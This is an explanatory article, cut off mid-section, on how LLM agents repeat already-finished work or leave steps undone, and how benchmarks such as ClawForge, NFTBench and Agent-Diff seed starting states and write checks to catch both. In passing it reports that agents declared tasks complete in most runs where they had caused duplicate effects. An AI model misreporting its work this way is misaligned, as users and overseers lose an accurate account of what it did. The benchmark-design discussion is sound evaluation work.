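# Duplicate and redundant actions by LLM agents on partly finished tasks, and how benchmarks test for them

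## What counts as repeating work that is already done

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent connects the model to tools, such as functions that search a calendar, edit a file or send an email, and runs the tools the model selects until a task is complete. People often give agents tasks that are already partly done. A colleague may have created the calendar event, an earlier run may have fixed the bug, or a payment request that seemed to fail may have gone through. If the agent repeats the work, the result may be two events, damage to working code, or a customer who pays twice. If the agent does nothing, any unfinished part of the task stays unfinished. Several benchmarks (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) from 2026 test how agents handle this situation.

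### An agent, its tools and the state they change

The programmer Simon Willison defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". On each pass, the model reads the instruction and the record of the run so far, then writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names a function and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model makes no tool call or the run reaches a step limit.

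Suppose someone asks an agent to set up the release of version 2.4 of a program, which needs a task on the team's board and a calendar event for the launch meeting. Both are artifacts, meaning objects that a task creates or keeps, as are files, orders, scheduled jobs and code changes. A colleague added the board task yesterday, but nobody has created the event. The agent has four tools: `list_tasks`, `create_task`, `list_events` and `create_event`. Calling a list tool is a read, which only retrieves information, and calling a create tool is a write, which changes something outside the agent. A careful agent lists the tasks, finds the one for the release, lists the events, finds none, creates the event and stops. A careless agent creates a task and an event straight away and gets a success message for each, because the board allows two tasks with the same title.

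The board and the calendar hold persistent state, which is information that existed before the run and remains after it, so the second task stays on the board after the agent has stopped. Anthropic's 2026 guide to testing agents distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

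### Idempotent calls

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Formally, if *f(x)* is the state after applying the operation to state *x*, then *f* is idempotent if *f(f(x)) = f(x)* for every *x*. "Set the status of this task to done" is idempotent because the status is "done" after one call or two, whatever it was before. "Create a task" is not idempotent, because each call adds another task to the board.

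Web developers have long relied on this distinction. RFC 9110, the June 2022 version of the HTTP standard, calls a request from a browser or other program to a server "safe" if it is essentially read-only. A request is idempotent if the "intended effect on the server of multiple identical requests" is the same as the effect of a single one. All safe requests are idempotent, and so are PUT and DELETE. A PUT request sets the contents of an item at an address the program chooses, so repeating it still leaves one item. A POST request hands data to the server, which often creates a new item and picks its address, so repeating it may create a second item.

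Repeating a PUT request is harmless, even though PUT creates the item if nothing exists at the address yet. The request identifies the item, so the second attempt acts on the same one. Some services offer the same protection for calls like `create_task` by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with a write so that the service carries it out only once, even if the call is repeated.

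The definition covers only the intended effect of a request. Under RFC 9110, a server may still log each request separately and answer the second differently from the first. The formula also assumes that nobody else acts between the two calls. If a colleague reopens the release task after the first "set status to done", a late repeat undoes the colleague's change, even though the operation is idempotent.

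*Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, a 2012 article by the engineer Pat Helland in the magazine ACM Queue, gives everyday examples. Sweeping the floor is idempotent. Withdrawing $1 billion is not, but processing "withdrawal XYZ" for $1 billion if nobody has processed it yet is. Baking a cake is not idempotent, but baking one starting from a shopping list is, if "you don't care about money". That condition matters because whether a repeat is harmless depends on which effects someone has decided to count. Helland leaves out log entries, server load and memory fragmentation because they are irrelevant to the application's purpose.

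The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool with `readOnlyHint` if it only reads data and `idempotentHint` if it is safe to repeat (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Software that follows the standard has to treat an unlabeled tool as one that writes and is not safe to repeat. Many developers leave the labels off, and a label doesn't guarantee how a tool behaves, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete files.

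### Idempotent agents

Labels describe single calls, but an agent makes many calls and chooses them as it goes, so it needs its own definition. An agent is idempotent on a task if it reaches the required end state whether the work is untouched, half-finished or finished when the run begins. If *A(x)* is the state the agent leaves after starting from *x*, and *g* is the required end state, then the agent is idempotent when *A(x) = g* for every starting state in question, including *g* itself.

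It follows that a second run changes nothing, since *A(A(x)) = A(g) = g = A(x)*. The reverse does not hold. An agent that never does anything leaves every state as it was, so *A(x) = x*, and it satisfies *A(A(x)) = A(x)* perfectly while being useless. The formula for a call is therefore too weak for an agent, which must also get the work done. The release example shows how three simple policies fare:

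| Start of the run | Never looks, always creates | Looks, then creates what is missing | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task, no event | Correct | Correct | Task and event missing |
| Task exists, event missing | Two tasks, one event | Correct | Event missing |
| Task and event exist | Two tasks, two events | Correct | Correct |

An agent can be idempotent even if its tools are not. It can call `list_tasks` first and then call `create_task` only if the task is absent. This check serves as the condition "if nobody has processed it yet" in Helland's withdrawal example. RFC 9110 similarly advises that an ordinary program should not automatically repeat a non-idempotent request unless it can tell that the repeat is harmless or that the server never applied the original. One of its examples is a program that works on a version control repository, which stores successive revisions of code.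 After a lost connection, the program checks the revisions, reverts or repairs any partly applied changes, and then tries again.

An agent can duplicate work even when its tools are idempotent. For example, saving a text under a given file name is idempotent, but an agent that makes up a new file name on every run will leave two copies of the release notes after two runs.

The notation *A(x)* simplifies in two ways. First, a model may make different calls on two runs from the same start, so in practice idempotence is a rate over many runs rather than a yes or no. Second, *A(x)* covers only the end state, so an agent that creates a second release task, notices it and deletes it still reaches *g*. Such a duplicate hardly matters on a task board, but it does matter when it is an email or a bank charge.

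### Redundant actions and duplicate effects

Listing the calendar twice wastes a little time and computing, while booking the same meeting twice sends every invitee two invitations. A test that treats these repetitions as equivalent will unfairly penalize agents that only repeat a lookup.

*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on memory for agents, defines an action as redundant if it reveals no new information, causes no change of state relevant to the task, and satisfies no precondition for a later step. The definition considers only what was available before the action, so looking into an unopened cupboard does not count as redundant merely because the cupboard turns out to be empty.

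One classification divides redundant actions into five categories, three of which matter most here. A *repeated operation* tries to produce an effect that the agent has already achieved and that still holds, such as opening a door that is already open. A *failed retry* repeats a failed action without removing the cause of the failure, such as trying a locked door again without fetching the key. A *re-observation* gathers facts that the agent has already seen. The other two are unnecessary search, which continues after the agent has found its target, and unnecessary manipulation, such as taking an object back out of the place where it belongs.

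The same command can appear twice without being redundant. A task with several objects needs several identical "pick up" commands, and retrying a lock is valid once the agent has the key. Looking again is often necessary after something has changed. This matters for tests of duplicate work, because a second look at the calendar may be what keeps an agent from booking twice. The task itself can also specify whether a finished step may be repeated. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) treats this as something an agent has to track, along with the steps, their order and their status. For example, a second reminder email is a mistake if the user asked for one reminder, but correct if the user asked for one each week.

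Redundancy in this sense is common. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Ding and colleagues classed 16.4% of their own agent's actions as redundant, compared with 34.1% for PABU, an earlier method that keeps its memory as a written summary. Failed retries alone made up about a fifth of PABU's actions. A low rate is not always a good sign, because an agent that stops early has less opportunity to repeat itself. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school experiments, PABU had a lower redundancy rate than Ding and colleagues' agent (4.7% against 9.5%) but completed only 61.5% of the tasks, against 83.5%.

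The definition comes from simulated worlds in which repeating an operation, such as reheating a potato that is already hot, mostly just wastes a step. On a task board or in a billing system, the repeat creates another object or takes more money, so it is awkward to call it an action that changes nothing relevant. Such cases need a separate notion, the duplicate effect, which is an effect that occurs more often than the task requires. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) makes this precise by counting how many times each required effect took place during the run. The count includes effects that the agent later undid, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". A duplicate exists if the count exceeds the required number.

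The two definitions can give different results for the same action. For example, a request to charge a customer might time out. The agent looks up the customer's charges, finds nothing and sends the request again, and then the original request goes through as well. Under Ding and colleagues' definition, the second request was not redundant, because nothing available to the agent showed that the first would succeed. Under Li's definition, it produced a duplicate. Because redundancy depends on what the agent could have known and duplication depends on what happened, a benchmark needs to record both.

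### How work comes to be done already

Finished work has two origins. It may predate the run, like the colleague's task on the release board, or a bug that someone has already fixed when a developer asks an agent to fix it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tests the bug-fix case and reports that even strong agents frequently modify code that was already correct. An agent's own work also predates the run if an earlier run broke off after creating the task and someone started a fresh one. In all these cases, the agent can find evidence of the finished work before its first write.

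The other origin is within the run, when a write succeeds but the agent never receives the confirmation. Helland calls the time between sending a request and receiving the answer "the point of confusion". During it, the sender can't tell whether the other side has already done the work, will do it soon or will never do it. A timeout leaves the agent in this position, because the error message is the same in all three cases. Checking for existing work before the first write doesn't help, because the work hasn't been done yet. Users also can't rely on the agent to report the problem. In 90% of the runs in which Li found a duplicate effect, the agent had reported the task as completed.

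A test that starts from an empty environment cannot show how an agent treats work done before the run. As the first row of the table shows, an agent that looks for existing work and an agent that never looks both leave the same single task and single event, so checking the final state cannot distinguish them. The transcript may show that one of them listed the board, but not what it would have done if it had found a task there. Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClawForge* that most interactive benchmarks nevertheless start from a clean state. Lost confirmations are easier to set up, because a tester can start with an empty environment, let a write take effect and withhold the reply.

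## Choosing the starting state and wording the task

To test how an agent treats existing work, a tester places artifacts, called the seeded state, in the environment before the agent starts. The instruction has to suit the seeded state, because both affect what a result means. If the agent has no way to find a seeded task, creating a second one doesn't show carelessness. If the instruction mentions the task, a pass may only show that the agent follows instructions. ClawForge, the May 2026 benchmark by Lai and colleagues, generates partly finished tasks in bulk, and its published examples illustrate both good design and some pitfalls.

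### The five parts of a ClawForge task

ClawForge simulates an office workspace with a task board, a calendar, email, messaging, files, weather forecasts and scheduled jobs. The agent types one command at a time and sees the output. Lai and colleagues write a task as τ = (*x*, *S₀*, *C\**, *E*, *m*): an instruction, a starting state, a reference run, a set of checks and some metadata. Task 113, about the daily operations ("ops") setup for Boston, looks like this:

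| Part | Task 113 |
|---|---|
| Instruction (*x*) | The setup is "only partway done". Look over the board task, the review slot on the calendar and the recurring daily check, "finish just the missing piece", and email Alice a recap |
| Starting state (*S₀*) | The board task and the review slot exist, but the scheduled job for the daily check does not |
| Reference run (*C\**) | List the scheduled jobs, the pending tasks and the calendar, view today's events, add the job, send the email |
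| Checks (*E*) | The seeded task and review slot remain, no second task or event appears, the job exists, the email went out |
| Metadata (*m*) | Labels such as the scenario ("Existing State") and the main ability tested ("gap completion") |

A correct run needs only two writes, the job and the email. An agent that rebuilds the whole setup creates a second task and a second review slot. The duplicate guards then fail the run, because they check whether the agent created an artifact that already existed. An agent that finds the task and the review slot and assumes the job exists too will not create the missing job.

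A program generates all five parts from one scenario template:

1. It picks a template, such as a recurring setup with one piece missing.
2. It fills the template's slots with concrete values, including a city, a time zone, a recipient and a due date.
3. It sets the starting state by applying overrides to a base workspace. In task 113, the overrides add the board task and the review slot.
4. It writes the instruction using the same values.
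5. It carries out the intended workflow from that starting state and stores the commands as the reference run.
6. It generates the checks, also called validators, and adds the metadata.

Generating the parts together keeps them consistent. If someone later removed the review slot from the Boston workspace but left the rest of the task unchanged, a careful agent would create a review slot, and the old duplicate guard would fail it for doing so. The reference run shows that at least one sequence of commands leads from this starting state to a pass, although the checks also accept other routes. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, defines a task only by its instruction, initial state and evaluation.

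### What the 17 scenarios seed

Lai and colleagues group their 17 scenarios by the ability each one tests, and publish a worked example of each scenario. The table below regroups the scenarios by the starting state in the worked example, because that state determines what the agent should do.

| At the start | Right behavior | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing seeded | Create everything the task requires | Release Gate |
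| Some correct pieces | Keep them and fill the gap | Inbox, Release Recovery Runbook, Channel Incident Recovery, Daily Operations Commitment Loop, Delivery Update, Operations Review, Existing State, Completion Gap, Interrupted Workflow Resume |
| All correct pieces | Leave them alone and send the recap | Already Done Skip |
| A stale piece | Retire it and create the right version | State Repair, Wrong-State Replacement |
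| Evidence to weigh, some pieces seeded | Decide, keep the existing pieces and add only what the decision requires | Duplicate Avoidance, Branch Resolution |
| Evidence to weigh, nothing seeded | Decide and create what the decision requires | Multi-Source Decision, Contradictory Source Resolution |

ClawForge is a benchmark of "state conflict", but three of its 17 scenarios add nothing to the base workspace. In Release Gate, for instance, the agent has to create a file, a board task and a calendar event, and change a setting. Tasks that start empty can't test how an agent treats existing work, so an average over all 17 scenarios partly measures ordinary task completion. These three would be good controls if the same instructions were also given with existing work in place, but no other scenario uses their instructions.

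The tasks that require a decision are harder to classify. Task 133 (Austin) and task 337 (London) both ask the agent to read an email, a forecast and a calendar, then decide whether a review should happen live or by written update. Both reference runs open the same stored email, but only the Austin review stays live, so the deciding evidence must be in the forecast or the calendar.

The wording of these two tasks is also misleading. Both instructions tell the agent to "leave the next step on the board" and keep the daily check scheduled, but neither the board task nor the scheduled job exists, and the reference runs create both. In task 204, a Berlin release does have a board task, and almost the same phrase means that the agent should not change it. An agent that finds no such task for Austin might reasonably conclude that there is nothing to leave. A fairer instruction would describe the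 result, for example that the board should contain a next step when the agent finishes.

### A finished setup and a stale one

Task 251 starts with the New York release setup complete. According to the instruction, the setup "should already be in place", and the agent should verify the board task, the calendar meeting and the workspace's current model (the language model its assistant is set to use). The agent should then email the finance department a short recap and leave the setup alone "if it is already right". The reference run has four reads and one write, the email. Requiring the email is a good design choice because an agent that did nothing would otherwise pass.

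However, the email does not show that the agent checked anything first, because an agent that sends the recap immediately leaves the same tasks, events and settings as one that checks. A tester could tell the two apart by adding a version of the task in which the calendar meeting is missing. That version would need a clearer instruction, because the current one does not say whether the agent should create the meeting or just report that it is missing. An instruction used with several starting states has to make the right response to each one clear.

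Task 261 starts with an outdated, low-priority task on the board called `Existing Seattle release follow-up`. The agent has to mark it complete, add a high-priority replacement and put a matching meeting on the calendar. The board ends up with two competing next steps if the agent only adds the replacement, and with none if it only marks the old task complete. This scenario was the hardest for the models that Lai and colleagues tested, and the best model passed about 17% of its tasks.

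The instruction includes both "check whether the next step is stale" and "replace the stale next step", so the agent can learn that the step is stale without checking. In the published description of the workspace, the only other sign of a problem is the old task's low priority. Its title hardly helps, since the valid task in the New York example is called `New York existing release next step`. The instruction also gives no date for the new meeting, which the reference run books for 1 p.m. on March 10. A test of whether agents can recognize stale work should include evidence of it, such as a due date that has passed, the wrong version number or an email that reschedules the launch. The new meeting's date should also be somewhere the agent can read it.

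### Whether the agent can find the artifact

A seeded artifact tests whether an agent notices existing work only if one of the agent's read tools can show it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a general version of this point. Take two worlds that differ only in whether a certain record exists, and suppose that every read the agent is allowed to make returns the same results, with the same probabilities, in both. Since the agent can base its choices only on what it has seen, it is equally likely to act in both worlds before it asks the user a question. If the reads differ slightly, the bound becomes

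|*P₁*(act) − *P₂*(act)| ≤ *d*,

where *P₁* and *P₂* are the probabilities of acting before the first question in the two worlds. The term *d* is the total variation distance between the records of the run in the two worlds, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any set of possible records. When *d* is zero, no amount of care or intelligence helps.

In their experiments, whether agents acted on an ambiguous request depended heavily on what the search returned. In one experiment, a user asks the agent to cancel a reservation under a certain name, and either one or two reservations match. If two match, the agent should ask which one the user means. Across 36 earlier models, agents acted in 80% of runs when only one reservation matched, and in 79% when two matched but the search returned only the first. The rate fell to 54% when the search returned one record and a count of two,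 and to 20% when it listed both. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted when the search returned a count of two or listed both records, but they acted in 93% to 100% of runs when it returned only the first match with no sign of a second.

These agents were choosing between two records rather than avoiding a duplicate, but the design problem is the same. If `list_tasks` returns ten tasks at a time and the seeded task is the eleventh, the test partly measures whether the agent asks for the next page. That may be worth measuring, as long as the tool shows that more tasks exist. Filters can also hide the seeded task. ClawForge's reference runs list only pending tasks, which works because the seeded tasks are pending. If a colleague had already marked the task as done, that filter would hide it, and the agent might create it again.

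Some read tools are slow or missing. In LIMBO, the set of simulated services that Li uses to study duplicate effects, a search of sent mail can miss messages from the last 120 seconds, and one social media platform has no tool for listing posts. The two-minute delay can hide what the agent just did, but not what a colleague did yesterday. A tester who wants to study how agents handle existing work should therefore make sure the seeded artifacts are visible from the first step.

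Evidence can also be available but harder to reach. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left already fixed code alone in 65% of tasks when it had the revision history and a working test setup, and in 50% when it had neither. The comparison removes both at once, so it can't show which one the model relied on.

### How closely the name matches the request

The agent has to find the artifact and recognize it as the one in the request. ClawForge makes the recognition easy. The Boston instruction refers to "the next step on the board", and the board contains `Boston existing ops next-step task`. Many seeded titles include the word "existing", which colleagues rarely put in task names.

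A more realistic title for the Boston task might be "BOS: get morning checks running". But if the title is too vague, an agent could reasonably take it for a different task, and it would be unfair to count the new task the agent creates as a duplicate. A benchmark designer can vary the title but put the information that identifies the task, such as the release number or a link to the launch plan, in the description. A human reviewer who sees only what the agent can read should be able to tell whether the two tasks are the same.

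The starting state should sometimes include close matches that are wrong, because otherwise an agent could do well by treating anything similar as finished. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phone apps, describes a benchmark that seeds the data the agent needs together with "confusable distractors", and makes both visible through normal use of the apps. In a test of duplicate work on the version 2.4 release, a distractor could be last month's task for version 2.3. An agent that mistakes it for the current task will skip work that is still needed.

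The search tool's matching rule also affects the difficulty. In Li's environment, a search returns a record only if the record contains every search term. A search for "2.4 launch task" would miss a record that contains only "2.4 release next step", but a list of all records would show it. If an agent then creates a duplicate, it did look for existing records but searched poorly, and the tester needs the transcript to tell this apart from not looking at all.

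### Cues in the instruction

Task 204, the Berlin release, shows how much an instruction can reveal. The user mentions having "part of the Berlin release work in motion", says "the review sync is the missing piece", and asks the agent to "review what's there", add only the missing meeting and "leave the rest alone". The agent therefore learns that earlier work exists, which piece is missing and what to do with the rest, and it gets a reminder to look. It could refresh the handoff file (a note for whoever takes over the work), add the meeting without looking at the board, and pass.

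With cues like these, a task tests whether the agent respects a limit the user has set, rather than whether it decides to look for earlier work that nobody has mentioned. That is also useful to test, since real users do write "leave the rest alone" and expect the agent to comply, but a high score doesn't show what the agent would do without the cue. All 14 of ClawForge's worked examples with a seeded artifact have at least one cue, such as "only fill the missing piece" or "avoid recreating the existing setup". The 90% to 100% scores on the Already Done Skip scenario are therefore hard to interpret, because the instruction tells the agent to leave a correct setup alone.

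Wording can change results greatly even when the starting state stays the same. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, GPT-5.4 mini left already fixed code alone in 36.5% of tasks when the prompt told it to edit the code, and in 88.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first and then either fix it or make no change. Li's instructions normally end by asking for every action to happen exactly once, and one experiment removes that sentence to measure its effect.

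Agents can also see something useful and ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers placed a file with the complete solution in the agent's working environment. Agents succeeded in 55.9% of runs with the ordinary instruction. Prompting them to reflect when they discovered the file raised this only to 60.0%, whereas telling them to run the file raised it to 81.7%. A tester who wants to measure whether agents notice existing work on their own should therefore start without any hints about it, then add cues one at a time to see how much each helps.

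Removing cues requires care with the verb. "Create a board task for release 2.4" is a poor instruction if the task may already exist, because a literal reading calls for a second one. "Make sure release 2.4 has a task on the team's board and a launch meeting on the calendar" describes the result instead, so it makes sense whether or not the task and meeting exist, and doesn't reveal which is true. Neutral wording must still include everything the agent needs. The instruction in ClawForge's Release Gate example is to "confirm the current model", but the checks require the agent to switch to a particular model that the instruction doesn't name.

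### One instruction, several starting states

The best way to separate noticing from obeying or habit is to keep the instruction identical and change only the starting state. If a setup has *n* pieces, each either present or missing, there are 2ⁿ starts. A smaller set of *n* + 2 covers the main cases: nothing present, everything present, and each piece missing on its own. The Boston setup has three pieces, so it has eight starts, five of them in the smaller set. An agent that always adds a scheduled job and sends a recap would pass task 113 as published, but would fail when everything is present or when only the board task or the review slot is missing. A benchmark can also include starts with a stale piece or a distractor.

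*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a careful example of how to build such sets. Its agents manage non-fungible tokens, which are records of ownership on a blockchain. In one pair of tasks, the user wants to transfer a token to Bob but keep for themselves the money held in an account attached to it. The instruction is the same in both tasks, and the starting states differ only in whether the account is locked. If it is unlocked, the agent should withdraw the money and then transfer the token. If it is locked, the agent should stop, because the transfer would give Bob the money too.

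Wang and colleagues accept a pair only if each side's reference run fails on the other side. Running both reference runs back to back, in either order, must also fail on at least one side. In the release example, suppose the board task exists in start A but not in start B, and the calendar event is missing in both. The reference run for A creates the event, and the reference run for B creates the task and the event. Using A's run in B leaves the task missing, and using B's run in A produces two tasks. If B's run still passes in A, either the checks don't test for duplicates or the create tool is idempotent. In both cases, the pair can't expose an agent that never looks at the starting state.

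An agent earns credit for a pair only if it succeeds on both sides. Of the 45 pairs in the test set, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 42, while three of the 15 models solved at most two. A model with a fixed habit might get exactly one side of every pair right, and so pass half of the individual tasks but no pairs. If success on each side were independent, a model with the same task pass rate would pass a quarter of the pairs. Every model's pair score was within 5.4 percentage points of what independence would predict. The low pair scores therefore seem to come mostly from failing individual tasks rather than from a fixed habit, although the comparison is rough because tasks differ in difficulty.

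Wang and colleagues also tested whether the text reveals the correct response. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the instruction and other public text whether the agent should act, stop or ask a question. It was right 48% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer would have been right 52% of the time. The same check would be useful for ClawForge, where phrases such as "staged wrong" and "should already be in place" probably make the right kind of response easy to predict.

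Simple scripts can reveal other flaws. One script should do nothing, and it should pass only if the starting state already meets every requirement. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), which adds hazards to tasks from the app simulation AppWorld, repeats this check after planting new records because they can change the result. Another script should create everything without checking what already exists. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents with scripts because a success rate alone does not show whether an agent uses its observations beyond what a fixed routine needs.

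Several other benchmarks hold the request fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* combines the same bug reports with unfixed, partly fixed and fully fixed code. Zhao and colleagues change what a search returns, and Li changes whether a write that timed out took effect. *FinalityBench* (2026), a test of decisions about payments, has pairs of tasks that look identical when the agent must decide but later turn out differently. Because the agent can't tell the tasks apart when it decides, these pairs test how it handles uncertainty and can't test whether it notices a difference.

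Other benchmarks come close to isolating the effect of the starting state. According to *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows* (2026), AppWorld's task generators keep a request's template and change the data behind it, but they also change the values in the request. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, varies the names and dates in its instructions but does not systematically vary the apps' starting data, according to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026). ClawForge's worked examples each have their own instruction, so a difference in scores between two scenarios may come from the starting state, the wording or the amount of work.

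### What the ClawForge repository contains

ClawForge's code is public under the MIT License, although an appendix to the paper still describes the release as pending. As of May 2026, the repository contained the environment, task generator, evaluation code and files that split the tasks into training, development and test sets. It held 1,616 tasks, of which 362 belong to the 17 scenarios described here.

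Users can set how many tasks the generator makes for each scenario, but the documented settings don't change a scenario's meaning or checks. To run one instruction from several starting states, users would therefore have to edit the scenarios themselves, keeping the instruction the same, changing the overrides, and generating a new reference run and new checks for each start. Anyone who does this should publish the edited task files with the scores. The step limit also needs reporting, because it is 15 by default on the command line, 20 in the example in Lai and colleagues' documentation, and 25 in the paper's experiments.

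## Writing checks that catch both duplicates and missing steps

An agent can fail a partly finished task by repeating finished work or by leaving steps undone, so a test needs checks for both. An agent that rebuilds everything passes a test that only checks whether the missing pieces now exist, while an agent that does nothing passes one that only checks whether existing work is intact. The choice of records to examine matters as much as the rule applied to them, because some mistakes leave no trace in the records a tester chooses.

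### Four kinds of evidence

In the version 2.4 example, the board already has the release task, but the calendar lacks the launch meeting. A tester can judge a run from the agent's commands, the final state of the board and calendar, the difference between their starting and final states, or an effect ledger. The ledger is the test environment's record of every write that took effect, and the agent can't see it.

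An agent's commands are easy to collect, and a simple test compares them with those in a reference run. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a post about a benchmark of business tasks, shows why such a test is brittle. Its example requires four calls in a fixed order: look up a hotel booking, look up the customer's profile, change the booking and update the support ticket. The test would fail an agent that opened the ticket first, skipped the profile or repeated a lookup after a temporary error, even if the booking ended up correct. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) add in *Agent-Diff* that even the expected sequence of calls does not guarantee the intended change of state.

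Checking the final state avoids this problem because any route to the right result passes, but the final state alone doesn't show which artifacts are new. To find out, a tester can copy the data before and after the run, then list the records that the run added, deleted or changed. Agent-Diff, a benchmark built on this method, matches records by primary key, the identifier that a database gives each record. If an agent renames the release task, the identifier stays the same, so the list contains one changed task rather than one deleted and one added.

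An effect ledger also covers what happened between the two copies. It differs from a list of commands because a command can fail or change nothing. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) injects faults into agents' tool calls. When replies were lost or late, three simple setups each repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials. The 11 distinct requests that never took effect twice were all status changes that the service makes only if the earlier status is right. Once the first request had changed the status, repeating it could fail. A tester who counted commands could therefore record duplicates that never happened.

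A ledger can also reveal repeated actions when the final result is correct. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, tested an agent that crashed just after an outside service saved the third of six steps, but before the agent could record that step as done. All 24 runs eventually produced exactly the right output, but the service had stored 174 effects instead of the 144 expected from one effect per step.

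Three awkward cases show how the kinds of evidence differ. In each one, the agent should have left the release task alone.

| What the agent does | Command sequence | Final state | State difference | Effect ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a second task, then deletes it | A create call and a delete call | No trace | No trace | One creation, one deletion |
| Deletes the original task, then recreates it | A delete call and a create call | One task, which looks right unless the check compares identifiers | One task deleted, one added | One deletion, one creation |
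| Creates the same task under another name | A create call with a new title | Two tasks, but only one with the original title | One task added | One creation |

An agent that deletes a duplicate it created may still have done harm, since deleting a calendar event can't recall the invitations. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their simulated services because the agent can't see them. That makes the services easier to build, but it leaves a check with nothing to grade when an agent creates a meeting and then deletes it.

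Deleting and recreating the task is worse than it looks on the board. The new task may lack the original's comments, links and assigned people, and emailed links to the original may stop working. A check that only searches for the title will miss these problems.

If the agent duplicates a task under another name, the tester can't identify the duplicate even from a complete ledger. The ledger contains one creation, just as it would if the agent had added a different task that the user needed, and a search for repeated titles finds nothing. The tester needs a rule about which new tasks the agent may create, such as the one in ClawForge's Berlin task.

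### The checks for the Berlin release

In ClawForge's task 204, the Berlin release already has a task on the board and a draft of the release notes. The agent has to write the handoff file and add the review meeting to the calendar. Lai and colleagues publish five checks for it:

| Check | Condition | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Existing task | The Berlin task is still on the board | Deleting or replacing the task |
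| Handoff file | At least one new file has "handoff" in its path | Forgetting the file |
| Duplicate guard | The agent created no board task | Rebuilding the existing task |
| Calendar event | The agent created at least one event | Forgetting the meeting |
| Last command | The final command succeeded | Stopping after a failed write |

These checks use both the final state and a record of each command's effects, such as files created or tasks completed. The environment works out these effects during the run, then merges the record with the final state at the end. The check for the existing task uses the state, while the duplicate guard uses the record.

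The duplicate guard should catch all three cases in the earlier table. The agent can't avoid it by deleting the second task afterwards, because the creation is already on record, or by choosing another name, because the guard forbids any new board task. This broad rule is fair here because the user asked the agent to add only the meeting and leave the rest alone. The same rule would be wrong in task 263, about a release in Paris, where the agent has to complete an outdated task and create its replacement.

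The checks for the missing pieces are looser. The calendar check requires "at least one" event, so an agent can add the Berlin review twice and still pass. The guard protects the artifact that existed before the run, but no check catches an agent duplicating its own work. Requiring exactly one event would fix this, and ClawForge requires exactly one new scheduled job in one of its daily operations tasks. The published calendar condition also doesn't specify a title or time, so a meeting about something else would satisfy it.

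The check on the last command fails an agent that finishes all its work and then runs a harmless search that fails. It also passes an agent whose write failed if the agent then lists the calendar successfully, which leaves the calendar check to catch the missing event. Checking each required write separately would be more reliable.

None of the five checks covers the release notes or the workspace's settings. An agent could delete the notes or switch the model, contrary to the instruction, and still pass all five. Lai and colleagues present the list as representative, so the task may have more checks, but any such list covers only what its author thought to test.

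### Strict accuracy and partial credit

Once the checks have run, ClawForge summarizes them in two ways. Strict accuracy is the share of tasks in which every required check passes:

strict accuracy = (tasks with every required check passed) / (all tasks)

Partial credit is a weighted average of the check scores. If check *i* has score *sᵢ*, from 0 to 1, and positive weight *wᵢ*, then a run with *n* checks earns

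partial credit = (*w₁s₁* + … + *wₙsₙ*) / (*w₁* + … + *wₙ*),

and the benchmark reports the mean over all tasks. ClawForge lets the weights differ from check to check. The following illustration uses the five Berlin checks with equal weights and four imaginary runs:

| Run | Existing task | Handoff file | No new task | Calendar event | Last command | Partial credit | Strict result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
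| Looks but changes nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Fail |
| Rebuilds everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Fail |
| Forgets only the handoff file | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Fail |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Pass |

The agent that rebuilds everything and the agent that forgets the file both earn 0.8, although they need opposite corrections, so a duplicate can score as high as an omission under partial credit alone. Strict accuracy doesn't distinguish the two either, but it counts both as failures. Across the four runs, mean partial credit is 0.8 and strict accuracy is 25%.

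An agent that changes nothing earns 0.6 because the checks for the existing task and for the absence of a new one already pass before the run begins, and any successful lookup passes the check on the last command. The more existing work a task has, the more points an agent can likely earn without changing anything, so a score of 0.6 on the Berlin task doesn't mean the same thing as 0.6 on a task that starts empty. Publishing the score of a script that only runs lookups would give readers a baseline for each task.

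Changing the weights doesn't fully solve the problem. If the duplicate guard counts twice as much as each other check, rebuilding everything earns 4/6 (about 0.67) and forgetting the file earns 5/6 (about 0.83). But changing nothing also earns 4/6, and it would score better than rebuilding if the guard's weight rose any further. Publishing two numbers next to strict accuracy is clearer: the share of missing pieces that the agent supplied, and the share of runs in which it created something it shouldn't have.

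### Effects that nobody thought to forbid

The Berlin guard catches a second board task because someone wrote a rule about board tasks. A tester can instead list every change the task allows and treat any other change as a mistake. Pysklo and colleagues call this a closed-world rule, and Agent-Diff applies it to 224 tasks in simulated versions of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar.

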